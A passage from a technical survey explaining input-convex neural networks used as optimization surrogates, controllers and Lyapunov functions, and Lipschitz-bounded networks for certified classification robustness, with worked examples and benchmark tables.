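If δ = 1, then s = 0 and z = a. If δ = 0, then z = 0 and a = −s, which can't be positive. These are the two cases of max(0, a). A network with 300 ReLUs needs 300 binary variables, which have 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

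Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying them all. They first let every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. Its minimum can't be higher than the true one, so it gives a lower bound. They then pick one δ, solve the linear program again with δ = 0 and with δ = 1, and discard a branch if its bound is no better than a solution they already have.

This works well only if the bounds L and U are close to the actual minimum and maximum of a. With fractional values of δ, z can be anything from max(0, a) to U(a − L)/(U − L). If L = −2, U = 2 and a = 0, the correct output is 0, but the relaxed problem allows any value up to 1. If a later layer gives z a negative weight, minimizing the network's output pushes z up to 1, and the resulting lower bound on the output is too low.

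In an ICNN, the weights on hidden values are never negative, so minimizing the output pushes each hidden value z down to its correct value. Liu and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper on ICNN surrogates that the relaxed problem then has the same minimum as the mixed-integer program. They also trained an ICNN and an ordinary network to fit x² between −2 and 2 with similar accuracy. The lower bound from the ICNN's relaxation equalled the network's output everywhere, while the ordinary network's bound was well below its output.

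### When the linear inequalities are exact

An ICNN's linear program, described in the previous section, enforces only y ≥ f(x). It gives the right answer if lowering y never increases the objective or violates a constraint, because we can then lower y to f(x) in any solution. In the notation above, h and g must be non-decreasing in y. This holds if y is a cost to minimize or a quantity with an upper limit, such as pollution. It can fail if y has a lower limit or a fixed target, or if the objective decreases as y increases.

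For example, take the small ICNN from the previous section,

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

for x between −2 and 3. Its maximum is 2, at x = 3. But the linear program puts only lower limits on the variables s and t that replace the two ReLUs, so maximizing s + t gives no answer at all: the sum can grow without limit.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Liu and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell in advance whether the inequalities will be exact for a particular problem. It is easy to check afterwards by running the network on the chosen x and comparing its output with y.

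### Adding an upper bound

When the inequalities aren't exact, convexity also provides an upper bound. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between its endpoints. Here f(−2) = 1 and f(3) = 2, so we can add

y ≤ 1 + (x + 2)/5.

The relaxed maximum is now 2, which is correct.

If each of the n inputs lies between two limits, the possible inputs form a box with 2ⁿ corners. The upper bound at x is the highest value obtained by writing x as a weighted average of corners and averaging the network's outputs there with the same weights. Liu and colleagues prove that this bound and the linear inequalities together describe the convex hull of the network's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex relaxation of y = f(x) can be tighter. For ordinary ReLU networks, nobody knows a practical way to describe this hull.

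The upper bound can still be too high between the corners, so their algorithm splits the inputs' ranges into smaller boxes. Suppose we want the smallest x between 0 and 3 for which f(x) ≥ 1, which is x = 2. The algorithm first uses the linear inequalities alone and gets x = 0 and y = 1, but f(0) = 0, so it splits the range at 1.5 and adds an upper bound to each half. On the left, the line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) never reaches 1, so the algorithm discards that half. On the right, the line from (1.5, 0.5) to (3, 2) is the same as f, and the linear program returns x = 2.

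The algorithm splits only the inputs, so a larger network doesn't give it more variables to split. But each additional input doubles the number of corners.

### Food aid, oil wells and wine

Liu and colleagues tested three methods on problems from earlier research: an ordinary network encoded as a mixed-integer program, an ICNN encoded as a mixed-integer program, and an ICNN with their splitting algorithm. They used the commercial solver Gurobi and the open-source solver HiGHS, with a one-hour time limit. The table shows some of the solving times.

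| Problem | Solver | Ordinary network | ICNN, mixed-integer | ICNN, splitting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid, 3 layers of 50 ReLUs | HiGHS | over 1 hour | 2.6 s | 0.06 s |
| | Gurobi | over 1 hour | 0.04 s | 0.04 s |
| Oil, 8 wells | HiGHS | over 1 hour | 1,338 s | 339 s |
| | Gurobi | 352 s | 34 s | 241 s |
| Wine, 3 blends | HiGHS | 7.3 s | 5.1 s | 0.15 s |
| | Gurobi | 0.05 s | 0.04 s | 0.01 s |
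| Wine, 5 blends | HiGHS | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| | Gurobi | 26 s | 204 s | over 1 hour |

The food-aid problem minimizes the cost of buying and transporting 25 foods, with a palatability score of at least 0.5. Palatability was roughly concave, so the ICNN learned its negative. The lower limit on palatability then became an upper limit on the ICNN's output, for which the linear inequalities were exact. The splitting algorithm never had to split, which mattered because a box with 25 inputs has over 33 million corners.

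The ordinary network was more accurate at four of the six network sizes, and the ICNN at the other two. The best ordinary network's mean squared error was about 20% lower than the best ICNN's. But neither solver could finish within an hour with that ordinary network, so its extra accuracy was of little use here.

In the oil problem, each well sends its oil to one of two manifolds, and the goal is to maximize total production. The choice of manifold needs binary variables whichever surrogates are used. The networks predict flows and pressures that have to balance exactly, so the linear inequalities alone aren't enough. The splitting algorithm examined fewer subproblems than the mixed-integer ICNN, and with HiGHS it was three to four times faster when both finished. With Gurobi it was slower, because Gurobi handles each subproblem of a mixed-integer program so quickly that examining fewer subproblems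 didn't make up for the splitting algorithm's extra work on each one.

Convexity reduced accuracy in this problem. For the pressure drop in the pipes that carry oil up from the manifolds, the ICNN's mean squared error was nine times the ordinary network's. With eight wells, the best plan's predicted output was 1.288 using the ordinary networks and 1.215 using the ICNNs. Liu and colleagues attribute this 6% gap to differences between the trained networks. These predictions don't show which plan would produce more oil.

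The wine problem is to mix grapes from several suppliers as cheaply as possible while each blend meets a minimum quality. The ICNN predicted quality from 11 chemical measurements about as accurately as the ordinary network. But its prediction was convex in the measurements and the problem set a lower limit on it, so the linear inequalities weren't guaranteed to be exact. With five blends, each subproblem needs 5 × 2¹¹ = 10,240 corner values, and there are 55 inputs to split. After about 72,000 subproblems, the splitting algorithm hadn't found an acceptable solution. Gurobi solved the problem faster with the ordinary network than with the ICNN, so convexity didn't help in this case.

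### Is the best input to the network a good decision?

An exact solution to the surrogate problem can still be a poor decision in the real one. Two-stage stochastic programming shows this well because researchers can calculate the true cost of the resulting plan. In these problems, a company makes a first decision, such as where to open warehouses, before it knows the demand. It tries to minimize the cost of that decision plus the expected cost of responding to demand later. The exact problem needs a separate copy of the later decisions for every demand scenario.

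*ICNN-enhanced 2SP* (Liu, Oliveira and Kronqvist, 2025) replaces the expected later cost with an ICNN. The ICNN's output is part of the total to minimize, so the linear inequalities are exact. For the largest warehouse problems, with 50 possible sites and 1,000 scenarios, solving took 0.84 seconds with the ICNN and 84 seconds with an ordinary network. Training either network took about five minutes, plus the time to generate 5,000 examples.

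The average true costs differed more than the networks' accuracy suggested:

| Method | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| ICNN | 26,123 | 26,396 |
| Ordinary network | 23,556 | 30,195 |
| Exact problem, stopped after 3 hours | – | 30,279 |

The ordinary network's plan cost 28% more than predicted, although the two networks had almost the same average error on held-out examples (569 and 558). A likely reason is that the solver searches for the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to pick inputs where the network's prediction is much too low. In an ordinary network, such an error can create a narrow dip in the predicted cost, but a convex function can't have a dip surrounded by higher values unless that dip is its global minimum.

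On small investment problems with four scenarios, however, the ICNN's plans were 5% to 14% worse than the exact solution. Finding that solution took a hundredth of a second, so a surrogate makes little sense there. Liu and colleagues also describe earlier work that trained ICNNs to predict the cost of optimal power flow, the cheapest way to meet electricity demand within a grid's limits.

If the true function isn't convex, more data can't eliminate the ICNN's error. Suppose the true cost of a setting x between −2 and 2 is | |x| − 1 |, which is 0 at −1 and 1, and 1 at 0. A convex function's value at 0 is at most the average of its values at −1 and 1, so every ICNN has an error of at least 0.5 somewhere. If the data are spread evenly over the range, the best convex fit is symmetric about 0 and therefore has a minimum there. The solver could then choose x = 0 and correctly report it as a global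 minimum of the surrogate, although the true cost is at its maximum there.

This is a reason to evaluate the chosen decision in the real system or a detailed simulator before relying on it. If the prediction was wrong, retraining with more examples near that decision can help, but only as far as a convex function can fit them.

### Planning ahead in a building

A controller has to solve such a problem repeatedly. In model predictive control (MPC), it measures the current state, such as the room temperature, and uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over the next few hours. It carries out only the first action, then measures and plans again. Each plan has to be ready before the next action is due, so fast and reliable optimization matters more than for a one-off decision.

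When a controller plans several steps ahead, it feeds each prediction back into the model as an input. The composition rule for convex functions then requires the model to be non-decreasing in the predicted state as well as convex.

Chen and colleagues satisfy this condition with a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers z from one time step to the next:

zₜ = σ(Uûₜ + Wzₜ₋₁ + D₂ûₜ₋₁)

yₜ = σ(Vzₜ + D₁zₜ₋₁ + D₃ûₜ).

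Here σ is ReLU. As in the feed-forward variant, all the matrices are non-negative and the input ûₜ contains both the action uₜ and its negative. The prediction yₜ is then convex in the whole sequence of actions. The cost also has to be non-decreasing in the predictions. Total energy use meets this condition, but the squared distance from a target temperature doesn't, because it falls as a cold room warms up.

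In a simulated 12-storey office building, the convex network predicted energy use almost as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network, with an error of 0.054 compared with 0.051. When the networks were used to plan six hours ahead, the convex network's plans reduced energy use by 23.25%, and the ordinary network's by 11.73%. The ordinary network's temperature settings also jumped around, probably because the search ended in different local minima. A simple linear model of the building had an error of 0.240 and reduced energy use by 4.07%.

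Experiments in a real building were less favourable to neural networks. In *Input Convex Neural Networks for Building MPC*, Bünning, Schalbetter and colleagues (2020) used ICNNs to cool two bedrooms of an occupied apartment in Switzerland for five days each. The controllers kept the temperature within the comfort limits most of the time, and each plan took less than ten seconds on a laptop. However, the extra sign constraints for multi-step planning made the predictions less accurate than those of an ICNN that was convex for only one step.

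A longer study, *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods* (Bünning, Huber and colleagues, 2021), compared ICNNs with random forests and a linear model over 156 days in the same apartment. Predictive control saved an estimated 26% to 49% of heating and cooling energy compared with the thermostat, but this figure combines all three models. In a separate test on past data, the linear model had a lower median error than the ICNN at every amount of training data. It had 52 parameters, compared with about 1,000 for the ICNN, and finding a plan took 0.2 seconds instead of 3. The ICNN was slower partly because the software had to estimate its slopes numerically.

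A linear model is also convex, so it makes planning just as reliable. The linear model of the apartment probably did well because Bünning and colleagues built some physics into it, such as separate coefficients for sunlight at different times of day and a requirement that all coefficients be non-negative. An ICNN is more useful when the system is strongly curved, which may be why the ICNN did better in the simulated office.

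A minimum temperature can also make the problem non-convex. If the predicted temperature is a convex function of the actions, the actions that keep it at or above 21 °C may form a non-convex set. Monotonicity rules this out only when there is a single action, not in general as the 2020 paper on the apartment argues. For example, max(u₀, u₁) is convex and non-decreasing, but it equals 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only 0.5 halfway between them, so requiring it to be at least 1 leaves a non-convex set. The later study therefore guarantees convexity only without lower limits. The researchers didn't test ICNNs for heating, where the lower limit matters most. The office controller also had lower limits on its predicted states, so its plans weren't fully guaranteed to be optimal either.

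Later work has mostly tried to make convex models better at using past measurements. In *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control*, Xu, Zhi and Jiang (2026) compared a convex transformer with an earlier convex recurrent network in two simulated buildings. Planning eight hours ahead was more than five times faster with the transformer, and costs and comfort were similar. *Scalable Distributed Learning-Based MPC for Heterogeneous Consumer-Prosumer Building Aggregations* (2026) lists applications of convex models to power generation and to chillers and pumps in cooling systems.

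### Learning the cost of everything after the next step

Another way to speed up MPC is to plan only one step and add a learned estimate of all later costs, called the cost-to-go. If the original problem has linear dynamics, convex costs and convex constraints, the true cost-to-go is convex in the next state, so an ICNN suits it. Because the estimate is part of the cost being minimized, the linear inequalities that represent the network are exact.

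Turan and colleagues tried this on a simulated bioreactor with four possible disturbances at each step. Planning five steps ahead for every combination means considering 4⁵ = 1,024 scenarios. The one-step problem has only four and was about a thousand times faster to solve. In one test that started near the system's limits, the controller briefly exceeded a limit because the ICNN was less accurate there, but it still brought the system to its target. A controller with a simple quadratic cost-to-go lost control of the system in the same test.

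### Proving that a system settles down

Engineers also want to know that a system will return to rest after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function V proves this. It works like a measure of energy: V is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and always falls as the system moves. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2020) builds V from an ICNN g so that V has no local minimum apart from the rest point. With the rest point at 0, the construction is

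V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖²,

where σ is a smoothed ReLU that equals zero for negative numbers, and ε is a small positive number. The last term makes V positive away from the rest point and gives it a slope everywhere except there.

A second network proposes how the system moves, f̂(x). The model then subtracts just enough uphill motion to make V fall at a chosen rate α:

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · ReLU(∇V(x) · f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²,

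where ∇V, the gradient, points in the direction in which V rises fastest. If V already falls fast enough, the ReLU is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the correction makes V fall at exactly the rate αV. For example, take V = x², α = 1 and a proposal f̂(x) = x, which moves away from rest. The correction turns it into f(x) = −x/2, which moves towards it. The model is stable for every setting of both networks' weights.

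*Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) does the same for discrete-time systems. If V is convex and V(0) = 0, multiplying a proposed next state by a factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies V by at most γ, which gives a simple formula for a γ small enough to correct the state. *Globally Stable Neural Imitation Policies* (2024) uses an ICNN in the Lyapunov function of a controller that learns from demonstrations.

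These proofs apply to the learned equations, and a real machine may move differently. The architecture also can't ensure that V decreases for a system whose dynamics are already fixed. *Neural Lyapunov Differentiable Predictive Control* (2022) trains a convex V together with a controller for such a system, so whether V always decreases depends on the result of training.

Requiring V to be convex may also exclude some stable systems, because a system that has to follow a strongly curved path to its rest point, for example, can raise every convex V for a while. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* therefore suggests an optional invertible transformation of the inputs before the ICNN. The resulting V need not be convex, but it still has no local minimum other than the rest point.

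## How can a bound on a network's Lipschitz constant be built in?

Lipschitz-bounded networks limit the size of their weights rather than the signs. People mostly use them to prove that a small change to an input can't change the class a classifier predicts.

### From a gap between scores to a certified radius

A classifier computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, and someone changes the input by δ. The list of scores then moves by at most L‖δ‖. Say the winning score falls by a and a rival's score rises by b. These are two entries in the list of changes, so

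a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

The sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, so the gap between the two scores shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The prediction can't change while this is smaller than the gap to the closest rival, which gives the certified radius

r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this result and train networks to make r large.

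For example, if the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4 and L is 1, the radius is 0.7/√2 = 0.495. If L is 10, it is 0.0495. A common test radius for images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is 36/255, or about 0.141, so the prediction passes the test with L = 1 and fails it with L = 10. The test radius is small, equal to a change of 36 brightness levels out of 255 in a single colour value, or about 0.65 of a level in each of the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image.

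Computing the radius requires only the scores, so it adds almost no computation beyond the prediction itself. The radius guarantees that the prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong.

A large gap doesn't guarantee robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues describe a photograph for which an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, yet a change of about 0.07 closed it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph. Multiplying all scores by 10 doesn't increase the certified radius, because it multiplies both the gap and L by 10. Most designers therefore fix L at 1 and train the network to widen the gap.

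### Why the product of the layers' constants is too large

Multiplying the layers' constants usually gives far too high a bound for ordinary networks, and the error can grow quickly with depth. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and ½, and the next layer, after a ReLU, multiplies them by ½ and 2. Together the two layers compute the ReLU of each input, which has a constant of 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Ten such pairs in a row still compute the ReLU of each input, but the product is 4¹⁰, over a million.

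In a small image classifier that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, the product bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. When they trained the same architecture with a loss that takes the product into account, the ratio fell to 1.42 and the median radius rose to 1.02. The product bound can therefore be fairly tight with suitable weights. The architectures below are designed to produce such weights and also to fix the value of the bound in advance.

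### Dividing by the spectral norm

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divide each weight matrix W by its spectral norm σ(W). They developed this to stabilize the training of image generators, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones.

Computing σ(W) exactly at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector u and repeatedly multiplies it by W, then by the transpose Wᵀ, and rescales the result to length 1. Each round turns u further towards the direction that W stretches most, so the length of Wu approaches σ(W). For a matrix that stretches two perpendicular directions by 3 and 1, starting halfway between them gives estimates of 2.24, 2.98 and 3.00. Because the weights change little between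 training steps, Miyato and colleagues reuse the previous u and run only one round per step. The estimates approach σ(W) from below, so stopping early can leave the norm of the normalized matrix slightly above 1.

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) uses a looser version that rescales a matrix only if its norm exceeds a chosen limit. This change made training faster.

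The main weakness of spectral normalization is that it divides the stretch in every direction by the same number. The example matrix then has stretches of 1 and ⅓. After ten such layers, a difference in the second direction has shrunk by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The network satisfies the bound but is much flatter than the bound requires, which makes its score gaps and certified radii smaller.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, measured this effect using the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. This distance is the largest difference in average output that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two sets, so a 1-Lipschitz network that produces a larger difference makes better use of the slope it is allowed. On handwritten digits, a three-layer network reached 1.36 with spectral normalization and 2.16 with the same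 activation but weight matrices that don't shrink any direction.

### Orthogonal matrices

A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so all its singular values are 1. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network's matrices have norms of at most 1 and its slope is 1 almost everywhere, we can replace every matrix with one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function the network computes.

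Ordinary gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal. Parseval networks add a penalty for each weight matrix,

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm squares and adds up all the entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is cheap, but it has the same weakness as a monotonicity penalty: the matrix is exactly orthogonal only if the penalty reaches zero.

Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty, with the right step size, is the same as one round of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971:

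W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each round of the orthogonalization algorithm changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Anil and colleagues run this algorithm inside the network. Gradient descent adjusts an unrestricted matrix, and the layer uses the orthogonalized version. About 15 rounds give a close approximation but take too long for wide layers, so they use two or three during training and 15 or more at the end.

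Other maps are exact apart from rounding. Several start from an unrestricted matrix θ and form A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed. The matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

is then orthogonal, because its transpose is exp(−A), which undoes exp(A). In two dimensions, A contains a single free number a, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle a. The Cayley map turns the same number into a rotation by 2 arctan(a) in the opposite direction.

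| Map | Resulting matrix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(A) | one matrix product per term |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | a matrix inverse |
| Polar | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | an inverse square root |
| Cholesky | θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹, where L is triangular and LLᵀ = θᵀθ | a triangular factorization |
| Block reflection | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows | the inverse of a smaller matrix |

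During training, the program must compute the map on every forward pass and differentiate through it on every backward pass. After training, it can compute each matrix once and store it, so prediction takes no more computation than in an ordinary network.

### Almost orthogonal layers

A cheaper method called AOL, for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz, only rescales the columns of θ. In the form given by Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, it multiplies column i by

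Dᵢ = (Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The entries of θᵀθ measure how much pairs of columns overlap. To see why the result is 1-Lipschitz, write M for θᵀθ and yᵢ for Dᵢxᵢ. Because 2|yᵢyⱼ| ≤ yᵢ² + yⱼ²,

‖θy‖² = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ yᵢyⱼ ≤ Σᵢ yᵢ² Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| = ‖x‖².

If θ scales the two coordinate axes by 3 and 1, AOL divides its columns by 3 and 1 and produces the identity matrix, so no direction shrinks. Spectral normalization would divide both columns by 3, shrinking the second axis to ⅓. AOL does shrink some directions when the columns aren't orthogonal. For example, columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) give final singular values of 1 and 0.41. Most of the computation is a single matrix product. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, note that such layers tend to become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

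### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt itself, an architecture for image classification, has no such map inside the network. Its matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimizer keeps them so by multiplying instead of adding:

X ← X exp(Δ).

The optimizer uses the gradient to compute a matrix Δ whose transpose is −Δ. This makes exp(Δ) orthogonal, so multiplying an orthogonal matrix by exp(Δ) gives another orthogonal matrix.

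Large networks train with small steps, so the first few terms of the exponential's power series are enough. For the smallest steps, Hu and colleagues use I + Δ + Δ²/2. They add one or two terms for larger steps and compute the full exponential only if the norm of Δ is at least 1. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

Leaving out terms introduces a small error. When Δ represents a rotation by 0.03 radians, the shortened series lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million, so 10,000 such steps in the same plane would lengthen them by about 0.1%. To stop the error from building up, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. As with projection in lattice models, the guarantee depends on the training procedure, because arbitrary values for these weights would not form an orthogonal matrix.

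### The difficulty with convolutions

Most image networks use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position. A convolution is a linear map, but its full matrix would have more than four billion entries for a 32 × 32 image with 64 numbers per pixel.

Miyato and colleagues instead reshape the kernel into a small matrix and normalize that. This doesn't make the convolution 1-Lipschitz. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with ⅓ in every position becomes a 1 × 9 matrix with norm 1. But on an image of uniform brightness, the convolution adds up nine pixels and divides by 3, so every value away from the edges triples. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the convolution's Lipschitz constant is at most √n times the small matrix's norm, where n is the number of kernel positions that cover the same pixel. Here n is 9, so the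 example reaches this bound. Applying power iteration to the convolution itself can avoid this error, but making a convolution orthogonal is harder.

One way to make a convolution orthogonal is to use the Fourier transform. If the image wraps around at its edges, the transform splits the convolution into separate small matrices, one for each frequency (1,024 for a 32 × 32 image). Applying the Cayley map to each matrix makes the whole convolution orthogonal. However, every layer must then transform its input and transform the result back, even at prediction time. The calculation also uses complex numbers, which, according to Hu and colleagues, prevents such networks from fully using fast, low-precision hardware.

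Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) apply the exponential series directly, using repeated convolutions in place of matrix powers. Prach and Lampert report that SOC's developers used 5 terms in training and 12 for predictions. The original version repeats these convolutions for every image.

Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, build an orthogonal kernel from smaller orthogonal pieces. They also found that the set of orthogonal convolutions consists of separate parts, so gradual changes to a convolution can't move it from one part to another. Doubling the number of channels (the numbers stored per pixel) solves this problem for the convolutions their method can build.

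*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to common variants, such as convolutions that skip positions to shrink the image. Its software library computes an explicit kernel and then runs an ordinary convolution. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this took at most 1.13 times as long as unconstrained convolutions.

LipNeXt avoids learned convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues argue that when the kernel is small relative to the image, a convolution on a single channel can preserve all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel in each of four directions, and reverses the mixing. The shifts need no arithmetic and have no weights to constrain.

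### Activations that keep the slope

Orthogonal matrices alone don't give a network the full slope it is allowed, because ReLU erases all differences between negative numbers. As we saw with monotone networks, this keeps them from reproducing the absolute value at full steepness. An unconstrained network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer maps x to (x, −x), and the second adds the two results. Each layer has a norm of √2, so dividing both by √2 makes the network 1-Lipschitz, but this reduces its output from |x| to |x|/2.

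The MaxMin activation, which is GroupSort with groups of two, solves the problem by sorting each pair of numbers so that the larger comes first. It turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient.

Anil and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond ReLU. If every matrix has a norm of at most 1, and the activation is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on each number separately, then a network whose slope is 1 almost everywhere must be linear. In one experiment, they trained networks to approximate cones with 128 inputs, where the best possible score was 1. With three layers, ReLU reached 0.51, MaxMin 0.87 and sorting all the numbers in a layer 1.00. They also trained handwritten-digit classifiers whose slope was limited to 10. The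 ReLU network's steepest slope was about 8, while the GroupSort network came closer to the limit.

The absolute value also preserves gradient length, because it only changes signs. MaxMin is in fact an absolute value between two rotations:

max(x, y) = ½(x + y + |x − y|) and min(x, y) = ½(x + y − |x − y|).

LipNeXt applies the absolute value to three quarters of the channels by default and leaves the rest unchanged. Prach and Lampert show that networks with MaxMin activations cannot represent some simple 1-Lipschitz functions, and propose an activation with three linear pieces.

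### Residual layers

Many deep networks use residual layers, which compute x + g(x) from an input x. Even if g is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, as it does when g(x) = x. Replacing the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)g(x) with α between 0 and 1, keeps the constant at or below 1. However, averaging can reduce the layer's slope when x and g(x) change in different directions. Boissin and colleagues include this weighted average in their library.

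The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, subtracts a carefully scaled term instead:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The term Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) is the gradient of a convex function, a one-layer ICNN, so the layer takes a step downhill on a bowl. If the step isn't too long, two points taking it can't move further apart.

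We can check this directly. While the same ReLUs stay active, the layer multiplies differences between inputs by

I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖²,

where S is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active ReLU and 0 for the others. The symmetric matrix WᵀSW has eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the whole expression lie between −1 and 1. With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. It therefore produces the absolute value at full slope, even though it uses ReLU.

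Meunier and colleagues estimate ‖W‖ with one round of power iteration per training step and 100 rounds after training. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 22 seconds for a network with 27 CPL layers and 163 seconds for one with 135. A network using the Cayley map took 31 seconds, but its architecture was different. They also trained networks of up to 1,000 layers. However, a CPL layer may shrink its input in many directions, so the network's true constant can be well below 1 and its certificates smaller than they could be.

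A related layer, SLL, replaces the single norm with a separate scale for each neuron. In its simplest form it computes

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where D is diagonal with entries Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ, the same sums as in AOL. This takes a matrix product instead of power iteration, and the sums can't underestimate the norm.

Every other part of the network must obey the bound too. Batch normalization, which divides each feature by its spread across a group of examples, can magnify differences when the spread is small. Boissin and colleagues replace it with a layer that only subtracts the average.

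### Training for wide gaps

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny certified radii if the loss only rewards correct answers. To certify a correct prediction at radius ε, the right class's score has to beat every other score by more than √2 Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, this is about 0.2. The hinge loss penalizes any shortfall:

max(0, √2 Lε − M),

where M is the right class's score minus the highest other score. If M is 0.7 the loss is zero, and if M is 0.1 the loss is 0.1.

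Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class. Each class's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the scores are often so close together that the loss is nearly the same for a narrow gap as for a wide one. With two classes, the right class gets a probability of 60% if its score is 0.4 higher than the other's, and 67% if it is 0.7 higher.

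Prach and Lampert subtract an offset of 2√2 ε, about 0.4 here, from the right class's score, then divide all scores by a temperature of ¼. The gap of 0.4 now gives 50% and the gap of 0.7 gives 77%, so the network gains more from widening the gap. Brau and colleagues note that higher temperatures tend to increase certified radii and reduce ordinary accuracy. The offset involves a similar compromise. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that if it is extremely large, the best network gives the same output for every input.

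GloRo adds an extra class that means "not certified", whose score is the second-highest original score plus √2 Lε. In the example with scores of 3.1 and 2.4, the extra score is 2.6 when L = 1, so the original prediction still has the highest score and is certified at 36/255. When L = 10, the extra score is 4.4 and the network abstains. GloRo trains with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one. Later refinements include EMMA, which adapts the offset to the closest rival class, and the loss used for BRONet, which gives less weight to examples that already have a large gap between scores.

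### Uses beyond classification

Some image generators train against a 1-Lipschitz network that estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, and learn to reduce that distance. Lipschitz bounds can also ensure that a repeated calculation converges. If a network's constant is below 1, feeding its output back in brings any two starting points closer together each time. Brau and colleagues describe a use of this in simulating audio circuits. Differential privacy adds noise during training to hide the influence of any one person's data, and the amount of noise depends on how large a gradient one example can produce. Bounding the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights, instead of its inputs, gives a limit on that gradient before training begins.

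## How accurate are Lipschitz-bounded networks, and how far do their certificates reach?

Researchers compare Lipschitz-bounded classifiers by certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. At the usual radius of 36/255, the best published figure for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 has risen from about 61% in 2021 to 82%. The best figure for ImageNet is about 41%.

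### Progress on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The table shows clean accuracy (on unaltered test images) and certified accuracy at two radii. The figures come from Hu and colleagues' work on LipNeXt, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023).

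| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 2023 | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| *With generated images:* | | | | | |
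| LiResNet | 2023 | 83 million | 87.0% | 78.1% | 53.5% |
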